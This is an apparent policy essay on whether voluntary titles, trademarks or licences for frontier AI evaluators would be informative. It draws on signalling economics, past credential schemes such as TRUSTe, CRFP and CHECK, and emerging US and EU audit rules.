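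| Protection | Can anyone stop the wording? | Can Dana go on testing models? | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark in "EUR EVAL" | Probably not, because she has not used the mark | Yes | The owner of the mark, in a civil court |
| Royal charter for "Chartered AI Evaluator" | Probably not, unless a court found the two titles confusingly similar | Yes | The chartered body, through the courts |
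| Statute that reserves "AI safety evaluator" | Yes | Yes, under another name | A regulator or prosecutor |
| Licence to evaluate frontier AI | Yes, if the law also covers offering the work | Only with a licence | A regulator or prosecutor |

Dana may be breaking ordinary advertising law in all four cases. European rules on misleading advertising cover false claims about a trader's qualifications, including claims aimed at other businesses, and American false advertising law could apply too. If nobody has certified her, the word "certified" is untrue. A client who hired her because of it might be able to get its money back, whether or not a professional title for evaluators existed.

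The case is harder if Dana took a two-day online course and received a certificate, because her claim is then literally true. A court might still find it misleading, in line with the warning in *Peel*, if the course passed everyone who paid. If the course had a real exam, she would probably be safe, and the owner of EUR EVAL could do little except explain to clients why its own title was better.

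A statute could stop Dana from using the title, but she could change her website to "frontier model tester" the same afternoon and offer the same service. British law protects the title "architect", as it does "dietitian", but according to the Engineering Council, anyone may offer architectural services as an "architectural designer". Dana might still lose some clients if they had learned to look for the protected title.

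Only a licence restricts who may do the work, and its scope depends on how the law defines that work. Under California's new registration law, for example, Dana's position would depend on whether her chatbot tests counted as an AI audit. Britain restricts engineering practice in a few safety-critical areas, including dams, aircraft maintenance and railway signalling, and leaves most of the rest open. The Engineering Council would support more specialist registers where they are justified, but warns that broad restrictions could stifle innovation. A government could similarly require a licence to test whether models can help to build biological weapons, where a careless test might itself be dangerous, but not for chatbot tests like Dana's.

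A trademark is easier to extend across borders than a charter or a statute. A charter for British evaluators would do little against a false claim in San Francisco, and a German title law does not apply in London. The owner of a trademark can apply to register it in the EU, Britain and the United States through one international application, although each office makes its own decision and the owner must enforce the mark separately in each place. A small international body could therefore protect a distinctive name fairly quickly in most places where frontier evaluators work, without waiting for any legislature. It would have to accept that people like Dana could keep working, and that many of them could honestly describe themselves in terms that sounded almost as good.

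## What a title without legal force tells the people who rely on it

A trademark can stop people like Dana from using a title they never earned, but clients also need to know whether the people who earned it are good at the work. How good they are depends on how hard the title is to get and who applies for it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and several professions have tried voluntary credentials, with mixed results.

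### What a client can infer

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good, but a buyer doesn't and so offers a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of those for sale, so buyers offer even less. AI evaluation could suffer from a milder form of the problem. If clients cannot distinguish a thorough evaluator from a quick one, they have little reason to pay for the extra weeks of work, and thorough evaluators may find other jobs.

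Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that a credential can be useful even if earning it teaches people nothing, as long as it costs able people less to earn. For example, a title might bring any holder an extra £5,000 in fees. If a good evaluator needs £2,000 worth of time to prepare for the assessment, and a poor one needs £8,000 worth of study and repeat attempts, only good evaluators will find the title worth earning, so clients can infer ability from it.

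The inference fails if the assessment is so easy that poor evaluators can pass it by spending £3,000. It also fails if the title becomes so valuable, at £10,000 for example, that it makes sense for a poor evaluator to spend £8,000 to get it. So an assessment that was hard enough when few clients cared about the title may be too easy once many do.

EUR ING is a better signal of education and experience than of good work, because a careful engineer and a careless one with the same degree and the same jobs would spend about the same time gathering the paperwork to apply.

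Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) examined a minimum standard that everyone in a market must meet. Such a standard can help buyers, especially if they care a great deal about quality, because it removes the worst sellers and gives good ones a reason to stay. But it also reduces supply and raises prices, and Leland showed that a profession that sets its own minimum may well set it too high. A voluntary title doesn't legally bar anyone from working, so it should do less good and less harm. If clients began to refuse anyone without the title, it would start to work like the mandatory minimum Leland studied.

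### Who applies

Even an accurate assessment can produce a misleading title if the wrong people apply. Suppose 400 of 1,000 evaluators are competent, and an assessment passes 90% of them and 20% of the rest. If everyone applies, 360 competent evaluators and 120 others pass, so 75% of title holders are competent. The figures here and in the table below are illustrative.

Established evaluators may not apply, however, because their clients already know them. If only 10% of competent evaluators apply, but 60% of the others do, 36 competent evaluators and 72 others pass. Only 33% of title holders are then competent, compared with 41% of people without the title. A client would do slightly better to choose someone without the title, even though the assessors are as accurate as before.

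| Illustrative case | Title holders | Competent share of holders | Competent share of non-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone applies | 480 | 75% | 8% |
| 10% of the competent and 60% of the rest apply | 108 | 33% | 41% |
| Same applicants, but only 5% of the weak ones pass | 54 | 67% | 38% |
| Original assessment, but 40% of the competent apply | 216 | 67% | 33% |

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses Bayes' theorem to show that a certificate should raise a client's confidence only if good candidates are more likely to hold it than bad ones. The title fails this test in the second case, where 9% of competent evaluators hold it and 12% of weak ones do. A competent applicant is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a weak one, but weak evaluators are six times as likely to apply.

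The last two rows show two ways to raise the share of title holders who are competent to two thirds. Assessors could become much stricter with weak candidates, or the scheme could attract more good candidates. The second option would give clients four times as many holders to choose from as the first would.

Nobody appears to know how often good and bad AI evaluators would apply, and a sixfold difference may be too pessimistic. But the second case shows how a certificate could become a sign of inexperience, as Groves and colleagues feared. One of their interviewees said that many people already doing the work "don't need another certification". Another, who had a stake in certification, admitted that some certificates imply real ability while others "just look nice", and that it is hard to tell them apart.

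Edelman found something like the second case among websites. TRUSTe, a private body, let sites display its privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the web's most popular. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites, supplied the data on their behaviour. It gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's programs on a virtual computer to look for spyware. The paper discloses that Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

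By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Edelman also looked separately at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, in case TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which have more ways to fail. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn the seal and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. This could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send. A site could improve its privacy policy, earn the seal and go on sending junk. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the seal misled people who took it as a general endorsement than that TRUSTe broke its own rules.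 Clients might make the same mistake with a title for AI evaluators if they took a judgment about someone's training as a judgment about their reports.

The seal also became less reliable over time. Judged by their later behaviour, 1.8% of the sites that held it in January 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those that held it in January 2006. Reputable companies had founded TRUSTe, partly because they preferred a private seal to government regulation. Edelman suggests that less trustworthy sites could then profit from the reputation the early members had given the seal, because users were slow to notice the change. If a title's first holders came from AISI and METR, clients might likewise trust it for years because of them, even if the standard had slipped.

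A rival seal, run by the Better Business Bureau (BBB), did better. The BBB examined applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves. Only 3 of the 287 BBB sites in the study (1%) were untrustworthy. This is encouraging, but with so few sites, three or fewer failures would occur about 7% of the time even if BBB sites were no better than the rest. The BBB's detailed checks also made the scheme slow. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

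### The price of a serious assessment

A title can also fail because few people want it. American states license professional engineers, and from 2013 software engineers could take a licensing exam in their subject. The exam was voluntary for most of them because most software jobs don't require a licence. According to NCEES, the national council that ran the exam, 81 people took it in its first five sittings. Only 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting, and the council withdrew the exam a year later.

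The exam had respectable supporters. NSPE (2018), the national society of professional engineers, said it had developed the exam with two electrical and computer engineering bodies and the Texas licensing board. The four organisations had been promoting licences for software engineers since 2007. But candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and IEEE-USA InSight noted that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. Someone with ten years' experience writing reliable software might have had to revise subjects they had never needed at work.

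These figures show that a client would almost never have met an engineer who had passed, and could have learned nothing from a particular engineer not having passed. They don't show whether the people who passed were good. EUR ING's rarity causes a milder version of the same problem, because so few engineers hold the title that a client can learn very little from its absence. An entry rule borrowed from engineering or accountancy could have the same effect on AI evaluators as the general exam had on programmers.

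The closest precedent for a peer-reviewed title for evaluators is probably the Council for the Registration of Forensic Practitioners (CRFP), a British body that looked at forensic experts' actual work before registering them. The government set it up in 1999 after concerns that bogus scientists appearing as expert witnesses were contributing to unsafe convictions, according to The Independent's *Cuts to forensic watchdog 'will cause miscarriages of justice'*.

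Sommer (2011), who was one of the lead assessors, describes the procedure in *Certification, registration and assessment of digital forensic experts*. Applicants listed their recent reports, and an assessor with experience in the same field chose at least three to read. The assessor had to be satisfied on about ten criteria. A lead assessor and separate scrutineers then reviewed the decision, partly to stop assessors from helping their friends. Council staff checked qualifications, and practitioners had to be reassessed after four years.

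This was a much better test of competence than letters confirming job titles and dates. Assessors chose which reports to review, which made it harder for applicants to submit only their best work, and some people failed. CRFP (2008) told the government's forensic regulator in a submission that those who failed included a number of serving police officers, who then received support and advice.

By then the register had 2,730 practitioners and more than 250 assessors. Over 1,200 registrations were in crime scene examination, but only 23 were in computing and four in podiatry. The smallest specialties had an obvious difficulty, according to slides on the website of the US National Academies, because their members all had to certify one another. A respected expert with a good file can still be badly wrong about a particular case, and according to the same slides, some discredited experts would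 have had no trouble getting onto the register.

CRFP blamed its slow growth mainly on voluntary registration. Sommer agrees that this mattered, but thinks the overwhelming problems were economic. CRFP paid assessors £40 per assessment, which took about three hours in digital forensics, when experts could earn £100 an hour from publicly funded defence work. Assessors put their casework first, and the delays created further costs. At £100 an hour, one assessment would have cost £300, nearly half of the £660 a practitioner paid in fees over four years. Sommer concludes that more thorough assessments cost more, which reduces the number of applicants.

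This makes it harder to achieve both repairs in the table at once. If a stricter assessment drove away half of the competent applicants in the third case and none of the others, the competent share of title holders would fall from 67% to 50%. Good evaluators are the most likely to be deterred, because their time is the most valuable and they need a title least.

A title for AI evaluators would also have fewer people to share its costs. CRFP charged £165 a year, which would have brought in about £450,000 from 2,730 people, and it still needed government money. At the same fee, 300 evaluators would bring in less than £50,000, which might pay for one member of staff. EUR ING avoids much of this expense because national engineering bodies do a large part of the checking.

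The forensic register may nevertheless have attracted the right people. According to CRFP, practitioners of borderline competence tended to stay away deliberately. CRFP was arguing for its own survival and had an interest in portraying outsiders as weak, but the claim is plausible for an assessment based on real casework. In the illustrative population of 1,000, if 40% of the competent and only 10% of the rest applied, 92% of the 156 title holders would be competent. But 588 of the 600 weak evaluators would keep working without the title. Clients who looked for the title would be well served, and those who didn't would be slightly worse off than if they had chosen at random from the whole profession.

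Not everyone regretted that few experts joined the register. Sommer quotes Chris Pamplin, the editor of a commercial directory of expert witnesses, who argued that no scheme can stop a thoroughly competent expert from making a mistake in a particular case, and that courts and professional bodies could already deal with bad experts. Pamplin's directory did its own vetting, so he was hardly neutral. But lawyers mostly found experts by personal recommendation, and a judge still had to decide whether to hear each one. The register gave lawyers and judges some extra information, but too few of them needed it to give experts a reason to join.

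The government withdrew its funding, and the register closed on 31 March 2009. Willis (2009) complained in a parliamentary motion, *Closure Of The Council For The Registration Of Forensic Practitioners*, that the closure left 3,000 practitioners in 29 specialties without regulation while the government was still consulting on what should come next.

### Letters that nobody checks

A credential can persuade clients even when it is false or misleading. In August 2010 Carl Stokes, a former firefighter, gave the organisation that managed Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, a sample fire risk assessment with a long string of letters after his name, and it offered him a contract shortly afterwards. A fire in the tower killed 72 people in 2017. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell fire risk assessor misled KCTMO over qualifications, inquiry hears*, the public inquiry heard that several of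 his qualifications did not exist or were "thoroughly misleading truncations".

The inquiry's final report found that Stokes had invented qualifications and lied about his experience, according to the NZ Herald. He had become the only fire risk assessor for 650 properties, which the inquiry's chairman called a ludicrous workload. Some of the letters after his name referred to real organisations, so a few phone calls might have exposed his false claims before the contract was signed. A public register would have made it easier to check his qualifications, but someone would still have had to look him up.

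False credentials do not fully explain the disaster. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) found that Stokes did not know the flats' front doors should have passed a smoke leakage test, something a competent assessor should have known. But he correctly advised that the doors needed smoke seals and self-closing devices. The inquiry also concluded that even doors that met the standard would have given little protection in the conditions that night.

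The missing door closers mattered more, because smoke from open flats filled the lobbies and hindered people's escape. Stokes reported loose closers in 2011 but did not check at his next assessment whether anyone had fixed them. In June 2014 another assessor, Leon Taylor, found some disconnected and recommended a working one for every flat. The inquiry saw no evidence that the managers acted on this. A reliable title might have kept Stokes out of the job, but it would not have made anyone follow Taylor's advice.

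Voluntary registers of fire risk assessors already existed, but nothing obliged the tower's managers to use them. The inquiry recommended regulating fire risk assessors and making their certification compulsory, FMJ reported. It also recommended that the law protect the profession of fire engineer and that an independent body regulate it. After a failure on this scale, ministers were no longer willing to let clients choose whether to use a register, and in February 2025 the government accepted both recommendations, at least in principle.

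People can also go on claiming a title after the body that awarded it has closed. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator’s notification 02-2023* (2023) describes a forensic practitioner who claimed to be on a list held by the regulator. He believed that the regulator had inherited CRFP's register, which had closed fourteen years earlier, but he could not show that he had ever been on it. Confidentiality agreements had prevented CRFP from handing the register over, so a lawyer would have had no list to check his claim against.

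### Whether credentials go with better work

Specialist doctors in the United States are a more encouraging example. They need a state licence to practise medicine, but the law does not require certification by a specialty board. Most specialists are certified anyway, which takes several years of supervised hospital training followed by the board's exam.

*Specialty Board Certification and Clinical Outcomes* (Sharp et al., 2002) reviewed research on whether certified doctors' patients did better. Only 13 studies met its standard for methods. Of the 33 findings in those studies, 16 favoured certified doctors, 14 showed no difference and 3 favoured doctors without certification. If certification were unrelated to quality, about as many findings should favour uncertified doctors as certified ones, so the 16 to 3 split is reasonable evidence that certification gives patients some information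 about a doctor's quality.

The studies cannot easily show that certification made the doctors better, since good doctors may be more likely to pass. Either way, a patient is more likely to get a good doctor by choosing a certified one. The comparison would be less reliable if certified doctors tended to work in better hospitals or treat healthier patients, because some of their better results would then come from the hospital or the patients' health. Researchers can adjust for such differences, but never completely.

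Board certification also differs from the software exam and the forensic register in that most good practitioners hold it. A doctor's lack of certification is therefore informative too, and a patient might reasonably ask about it.

Evidence on compulsory licences is mixed. American states and cities began requiring midwives to have a licence at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) compared places that had this requirement with places that did not yet have it, and found that it reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient licensing rules for dentists. Stricter rules raised prices but did not lead to healthier teeth.

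The results fit Leland's theory fairly well. Many early midwives had little formal training, so a minimum standard could remove dangerous practice. Every American dentist already had to meet a standard, and making it tougher mainly seems to have limited competition. Frontier AI evaluation resembles both cases. Anyone may call themselves an evaluator, as with the midwives, but the people who now test frontier models are few, and many are highly trained. A licence would be easier to justify if a study showed that incompetent evaluators were doing a substantial share of the work, but no such study appears to exist.

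### When a voluntary title is informative

The assessment has to be harder for weak candidates than for strong ones, and a low pass rate does not prove that it is. TRUSTe turned away about one applicant in eight, but we can't tell from that figure whether it turned away the right ones. A committee for AI evaluators could test this by giving the assessment to some beginners and to experienced people whose work others had reproduced. If the beginners passed nearly as often, the assessment would be too easy or would be testing the wrong things.

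The scheme also needs the best evaluators, who have the least to gain from it. It could make applying easier for them by accepting evaluations they had already finished, as the forensic register accepted reports, and by not requiring a general exam in another subject. Employers could pay the fees and let staff act as assessors during working hours. The committee could then measure take-up by checking what share of the people who led evaluations described in recent system cards held the title. If the share were still only one in ten after several years, clients would have reason to suspect that the title had become a sign of inexperience, and the committee should probably change the scheme or close it.

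Clients must be able to check a claim on a public register in a minute or two, even if the scheme has closed. From the beginning, the contract with title holders should therefore let another organisation take over the register. CRFP's confidentiality agreements did not allow this.

Finally, the committee must actually remove people. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years, although around 50 of its members were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure in January 2006. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints in the previous few years and concluded that none required a member to change anything. If a scheme with hundreds of members removes none of them for a decade, it has either chosen them extraordinarily well or stopped checking them. A few removals don't prove that a committee is careful, though, since it might be removing the wrong people.

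Regular removals could noticeably raise the share of title holders who are competent. If everyone in the illustrative population applied, the title would start with 360 competent holders and 120 weak ones. If a committee then removed a tenth of the remaining weak holders each year, about 71 would be left after five years, and the competent share would rise from 75% to 84%. This assumes that the committee removed no competent holders by mistake and admitted no new weak ones. The committee would have to find about twelve weak holders in the first year, which would probably require inspections as well as complaints.

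## How a voluntary title gains practical force through buyers, insurers and law

Engineers can ignore EUR ING because hardly anyone with money or authority requires it. Other voluntary credentials have become hard to work without, although no legislature created them. A large buyer may refuse to hire people without the credential, or an insurer may charge them more. Officials and judges may start to rely on it, and a law may eventually mention it by name.

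### Buyers, insurers, regulators and courts

A buyer can act fastest, because it only has to change its contracts. Since the mid-2000s the US Department of Defense has required people in many of its security jobs to hold a certificate from an approved list, which includes CISSP. Holders become eligible for the work, and the department doesn't have to judge every candidate from scratch. But a good security engineer without a listed certificate has to pass an exam, whether or not it tests skills the job needs.

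Frontier AI developers usually commission the evaluations of their own models. They could require evaluators to hold a title, but they could also drop the requirement once title holders became inconvenient. Their customers have better reasons to insist on it. A hospital group, for example, could refuse to buy a model unless a title holder had led an outside evaluation of it. One hospital group has little influence over OpenAI or Google, so this would probably work only if a government or many large customers made the same demand.

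Insurers could charge titled evaluators less for cover against claims of careless work, or offer lower premiums to companies that use the models those evaluators test. Some British motor insurers similarly give discounts to new drivers who take Pass Plus, a voluntary course taken after the driving test. Spence's theory implies that the discount can make sense even if the course teaches nothing.

Motor insurers can estimate risk from millions of drivers, but AI evaluation is a tiny field. Suppose 150 evaluators have a title and 150 do not, and that 1% of holders and 2% of the others face a claim each year. After five years, insurers would have seen about 7 claims against holders and 15 against the others. If the title made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 13% of the time. For years, an insurer would therefore have to decide largely by guesswork how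 the title should affect premiums, and might ask about it on the application form mainly because the question is easy to ask.

A regulator can accept a title as evidence that its holder meets a more general requirement, as the European Commission suggested national authorities might do with EUR ING. This saves the holder time and paperwork. The danger is that a busy official will rely on the title without reading the rest of the file.

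Courts may consider a title when they decide whether someone was negligent. English judges compare a professional with an ordinary skilled person in the same field, a test from a 1957 medical negligence case. An evaluator who advertises a specialist title might therefore have to meet a specialist's standard. Lawyers on both sides would probably look for that standard in the title's code of conduct, and a careful evaluator could use the code to show that the work was sound.

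Following the code would not guarantee a successful defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tug owner responsible for coal barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court decided that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. If a title's rules still allowed loosely restricted internet access for hacking agents after the accidents of 2026, a judge could well find an evaluator negligent for just following those rules.

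Finally, a legislature or regulator can write an existing credential into binding rules. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to use credit ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies in its capital rules for brokers, and other authorities copied the idea. Investors then had a legal reason to prefer a recognised agency even if they trusted another more, and for decades only a handful of agencies had this status. The recognised agencies later gave high ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. They also took their fees from the companies whose securities they rated. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

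### How CHECK gave a cyber security title force

British government departments hire firms to break into their networks so the departments can fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves firms for this work, known as penetration testing, through a scheme called CHECK. A qualified team leader also has to take charge of each test. For years, testers qualified mainly by obtaining a security clearance and passing a practical exam in which they attacked a specially built network.

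The UK Cyber Security Council began work in 2021 and later received a royal charter. It awards professional titles at four levels: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. Its standard covers technical knowledge, communication, leadership, integrity and continued learning, much as the Engineering Council's does for engineers. The Cyber Security Council licenses other organisations to assess applicants. Those licensed for security testing include CREST and the Cyber Scheme, which also run practical exams for testers.

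No law requires penetration testers to hold one of these titles, but the NCSC built them into CHECK, with the Practitioner title for team members and the Principal or Chartered title for team leaders. This made the titles close to compulsory for testing government networks. Testers without a title can still work for banks and retailers that do not insist on CHECK.

The titles supplement the exam, which can show that a tester is able to break into a network on a particular day but is a poor guide to whether the tester will explain the results clearly or supervise a junior colleague properly. But people who may have led tests successfully for years have to make another application, with fees and written evidence.

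No before-and-after count of CHECK testers appears to be public, so the effect on supply is uncertain. A shortage of team leaders would do the most damage. If a firm has four leaders who can each run 20 tests a year, and one decides not to bother applying, the firm can run 60 tests instead of 80, however many junior testers it employs. Experienced people close to retirement have the least reason to apply, so a scheme like this could lose some of its best leaders first.

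CHECK had two advantages that a title for AI evaluators would lack. Practical exams already existed, so the Council did not have to invent a way to test whether someone could attack a network. The rule also came from the NCSC, a national authority with its own experts, and the department being tested could not relax it to get a more lenient tester, as an AI company could if it set the qualifications for its own auditors.

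### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the agreement that led to the companies' pledge to hire auditors. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the agreement calls for four layers of control. The developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

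The accord imposes no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also said he was considering a 10-person board to oversee AI safety but did not say who might sit on it.

The accord sets no qualifications, so a personal title could easily satisfy it, but so could almost anything else. Desai points out that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

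The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Stan reports that they have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They could recognise a title at one of these meetings without waiting for legislation. Evaluators would then have a strong reason to apply for it, but the companies they audit would have chosen it. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, so a weak title chosen in January could last a long time.

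### Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois went further than the accord. Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety act on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026) describes its requirement for annual independent audits as the first in the United States. From 2028 it will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it.

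These conditions apply mainly to the firm. The act sets no separate qualification for the lead auditor, so a firm could satisfy it without employing anyone who held a title. But a title could help the firm show that it had hired suitable experts. It might be even more useful to the developer, which, if it fails to have a proper audit, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer's lawyers would want a record showing that they had checked the auditor's competence, and a certificate is much easier to put on record than a judgement about the quality of someone's experiments.

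In its client advisory *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. The firm advises developers to look for candidates early and to consider cyber security auditors who could learn about frontier models before 2028. A title would help with this search if it showed whether a person had experience in AI safety, auditing or both.

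The wording on qualifications was partly a response to lobbying. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that later amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information, among other things, and addressed concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. Anthropic may well have had good reasons for its concerns, but it will have to hire one of these auditors. If a law is going to recognise a title, developers will probably have views on how hard that title should be to earn.

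California's registration law is broader but requires less proof. The duty to register starts on 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and covers audits of the internal controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Many capability tests, including most of what Dana does for her chatbot clients, would probably fall outside it.

Applicants must list any relevant certifications or accreditations they hold, but they don't need any. A firm must make sure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, which fits the view that competence belongs to a team. The state will publish each firm's details beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. A title could therefore appear on a government website even though the government hasn't judged its value, and some clients will probably miss the notice.

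More importantly, the law allows the state agency to adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, which registered auditors would have to follow. The agency could therefore require every team auditing a frontier developer to include at least one holder of a particular title, without a new vote in the legislature.

California has already done something similar for accountants. Its law on AI audits treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its requirements on independence and team competence if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules do require accountants to be competent for the work they accept. But the exemption means that the accountancy board investigates complaints against them, and it gives a privileged position to a profession with little experience of frontier models. Legislators could refer to accountants' existing licence, code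 and disciplinary board, while AI evaluators had nothing comparable.

A second California law requires the state to convene working groups to set standards for the verification organisations it will designate. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a bill on licensing such organisations in early 2027, if the state's study goes as planned. A title body could give evidence to both states now, although both are mainly interested in organisations rather than individuals. MLex (2026) thinks other states will probably take similar steps to California next year.

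### Congress and a standards body like FINRA

Federal legislation was still stalled in September, according to MLex. Proposals in Congress include placing evaluators inside AI companies. If the government employed these evaluators, it would do its own hiring and security vetting, and a title would only help it shorten the list of applicants. A foreign evaluator with an excellent record and a title could still fail the vetting. A title would be more useful to the government if private firms supplied the evaluators, because it would need a quick way to reject unqualified people.

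In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of institution, a Frontier AI Standards Body. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, is funded by them and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to release a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

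FINRA requires brokers to pass qualification exams before they can sell securities. Brokers work for the companies FINRA oversees, so the equivalent in AI would be an exam for developers' own safety staff rather than for outside testers. A standards body hiring testers could accept an outside title or write its own entry test. If it became the largest employer of evaluators, its test would quickly matter more than any title it didn't accept.

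Nguyen and colleagues want to "turn evaluation into a profession", with stable careers, scholarships for people who agree to work in the field, and rules on conflicts of interest. They worry that evaluators will otherwise treat the job as a step towards working for a frontier company. A title might give evaluators some professional identity, but it wouldn't close the pay gap. They also warn that if the new body turns out to be an "industry stamp", few people will have reason to honour its endorsement. The same could happen to a title if developers paid for the scheme and chose its committee.

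### The EU Code of Practice

The EU already has a general requirement on evaluators' qualifications that a title might help to meet. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use adequately qualified independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

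These evaluators need substantial expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information. A title with a specialty endorsement could be good evidence of the expertise, but no personal title can show that an evaluator's employer has secure computers.

A restrictive title could lead to fewer outside evaluations because of one of the exceptions. A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched early and failed to find qualified ones, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. If only 40 people in Europe held the title and all were busy, a developer that treated it as the test of qualification could claim that nobody suitable was available. The EU could avoid this by accepting the title as sufficient evidence of expertise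 without requiring it.

| Opening | What it asks of the assessor | Timing | Could a personal title satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Independence, with no stated qualifications | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Yes, but so could almost anything else |
| Illinois act | Demonstrated competence, access to frontier safety experts and no shared financial interest | From 1 January 2028 | Partly, as evidence about a firm's experts |
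| California registration law | Registration, independence and a collectively competent team | From 1 January 2029 | Partly, unless the agency adopts a title as a standard |
| Virginia study | Not yet decided | Bill possible in early 2027 | Only if legislators choose to include one |
| Hassabis's standards body | Ability to test for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities | No date | Possibly, as a hiring requirement |
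| EU Code of Practice | Expertise, evaluation experience and information security | Already applies to signatories | For expertise and experience, but not for security |

### Whether to start now or wait

The best argument for creating a title early is that legislators refer to credentials that already exist, as California did with the accountancy licence. Virginia may write its bill within months, and California's agency has about two years to prepare its registry. If a credible title existed by then, officials could name it alongside the accountancy licence. If evaluators wait until the science settles, the rules may already favour people from other professions.

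However, a body that opened in mid-2027 and required two years of supervised evaluations would not produce its first ordinary title holders until mid-2029, about eighteen months after Illinois's audit requirement begins. Until then, the only title holders would be its founders and people admitted on the basis of past work. A committee rushing to supply auditors for 2028 would be tempted to admit too many people on that basis.

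In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the auditor registry was "premature" because, without clear standards, it would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public hearings. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive called the bill a good first step and compared registered AI auditors to the people who audit company accounts. The Chamber's objection is reasonable, even though it represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, because clients can easily mistake registration for approval. Legislators passed the bill but moved the start of registration from 2027 to 2029, which gives more time to write the standards.

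The science may not be ready by then. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that experts agree little about the key risks of AI or how they might arise, so legislators could easily write the wrong specialties into a statute. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that any standards body call its early evaluation results provisional. They would also rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than a single test result, because models change so quickly. A title has a similar weakness if it certifies a person's skills once and a law then relies on it for years.

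If a law named the wrong title, outsiders would bear the harm. Callum, the self-taught red-teamer, might be the best person available to test a model's hacking ability, but a law that named a title with a degree requirement would exclude him. Academics who run two or three evaluations a year might not bother to apply. Foreign evaluators could find that each state recognised a different title. The loss would be hard to notice, because nobody would see the flaws these people would have found.

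Firms that already have accreditation would suffer much less. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent review of their work, and recommends accreditation where appropriate, which Schellman could show immediately. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, also sells in this market, and Desai praises its new joint product, which combines a traditional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Large firms can spread the cost of accreditation over many clients, while a non-profit with six researchers may have to give up an evaluation to pay for it.

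Desai can have these interests and still be right about the problem. An evaluator who helped design a developer's controls should not audit them, and a binding rule should forbid it. Desai also accepts that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Her argument supports rules on independence and disclosure much better than it supports reserving audits for firms like hers. The non-profits have the opposite interest, since an accreditation rule might exclude them, so legislators should be equally careful with their claims that credentials are unnecessary.

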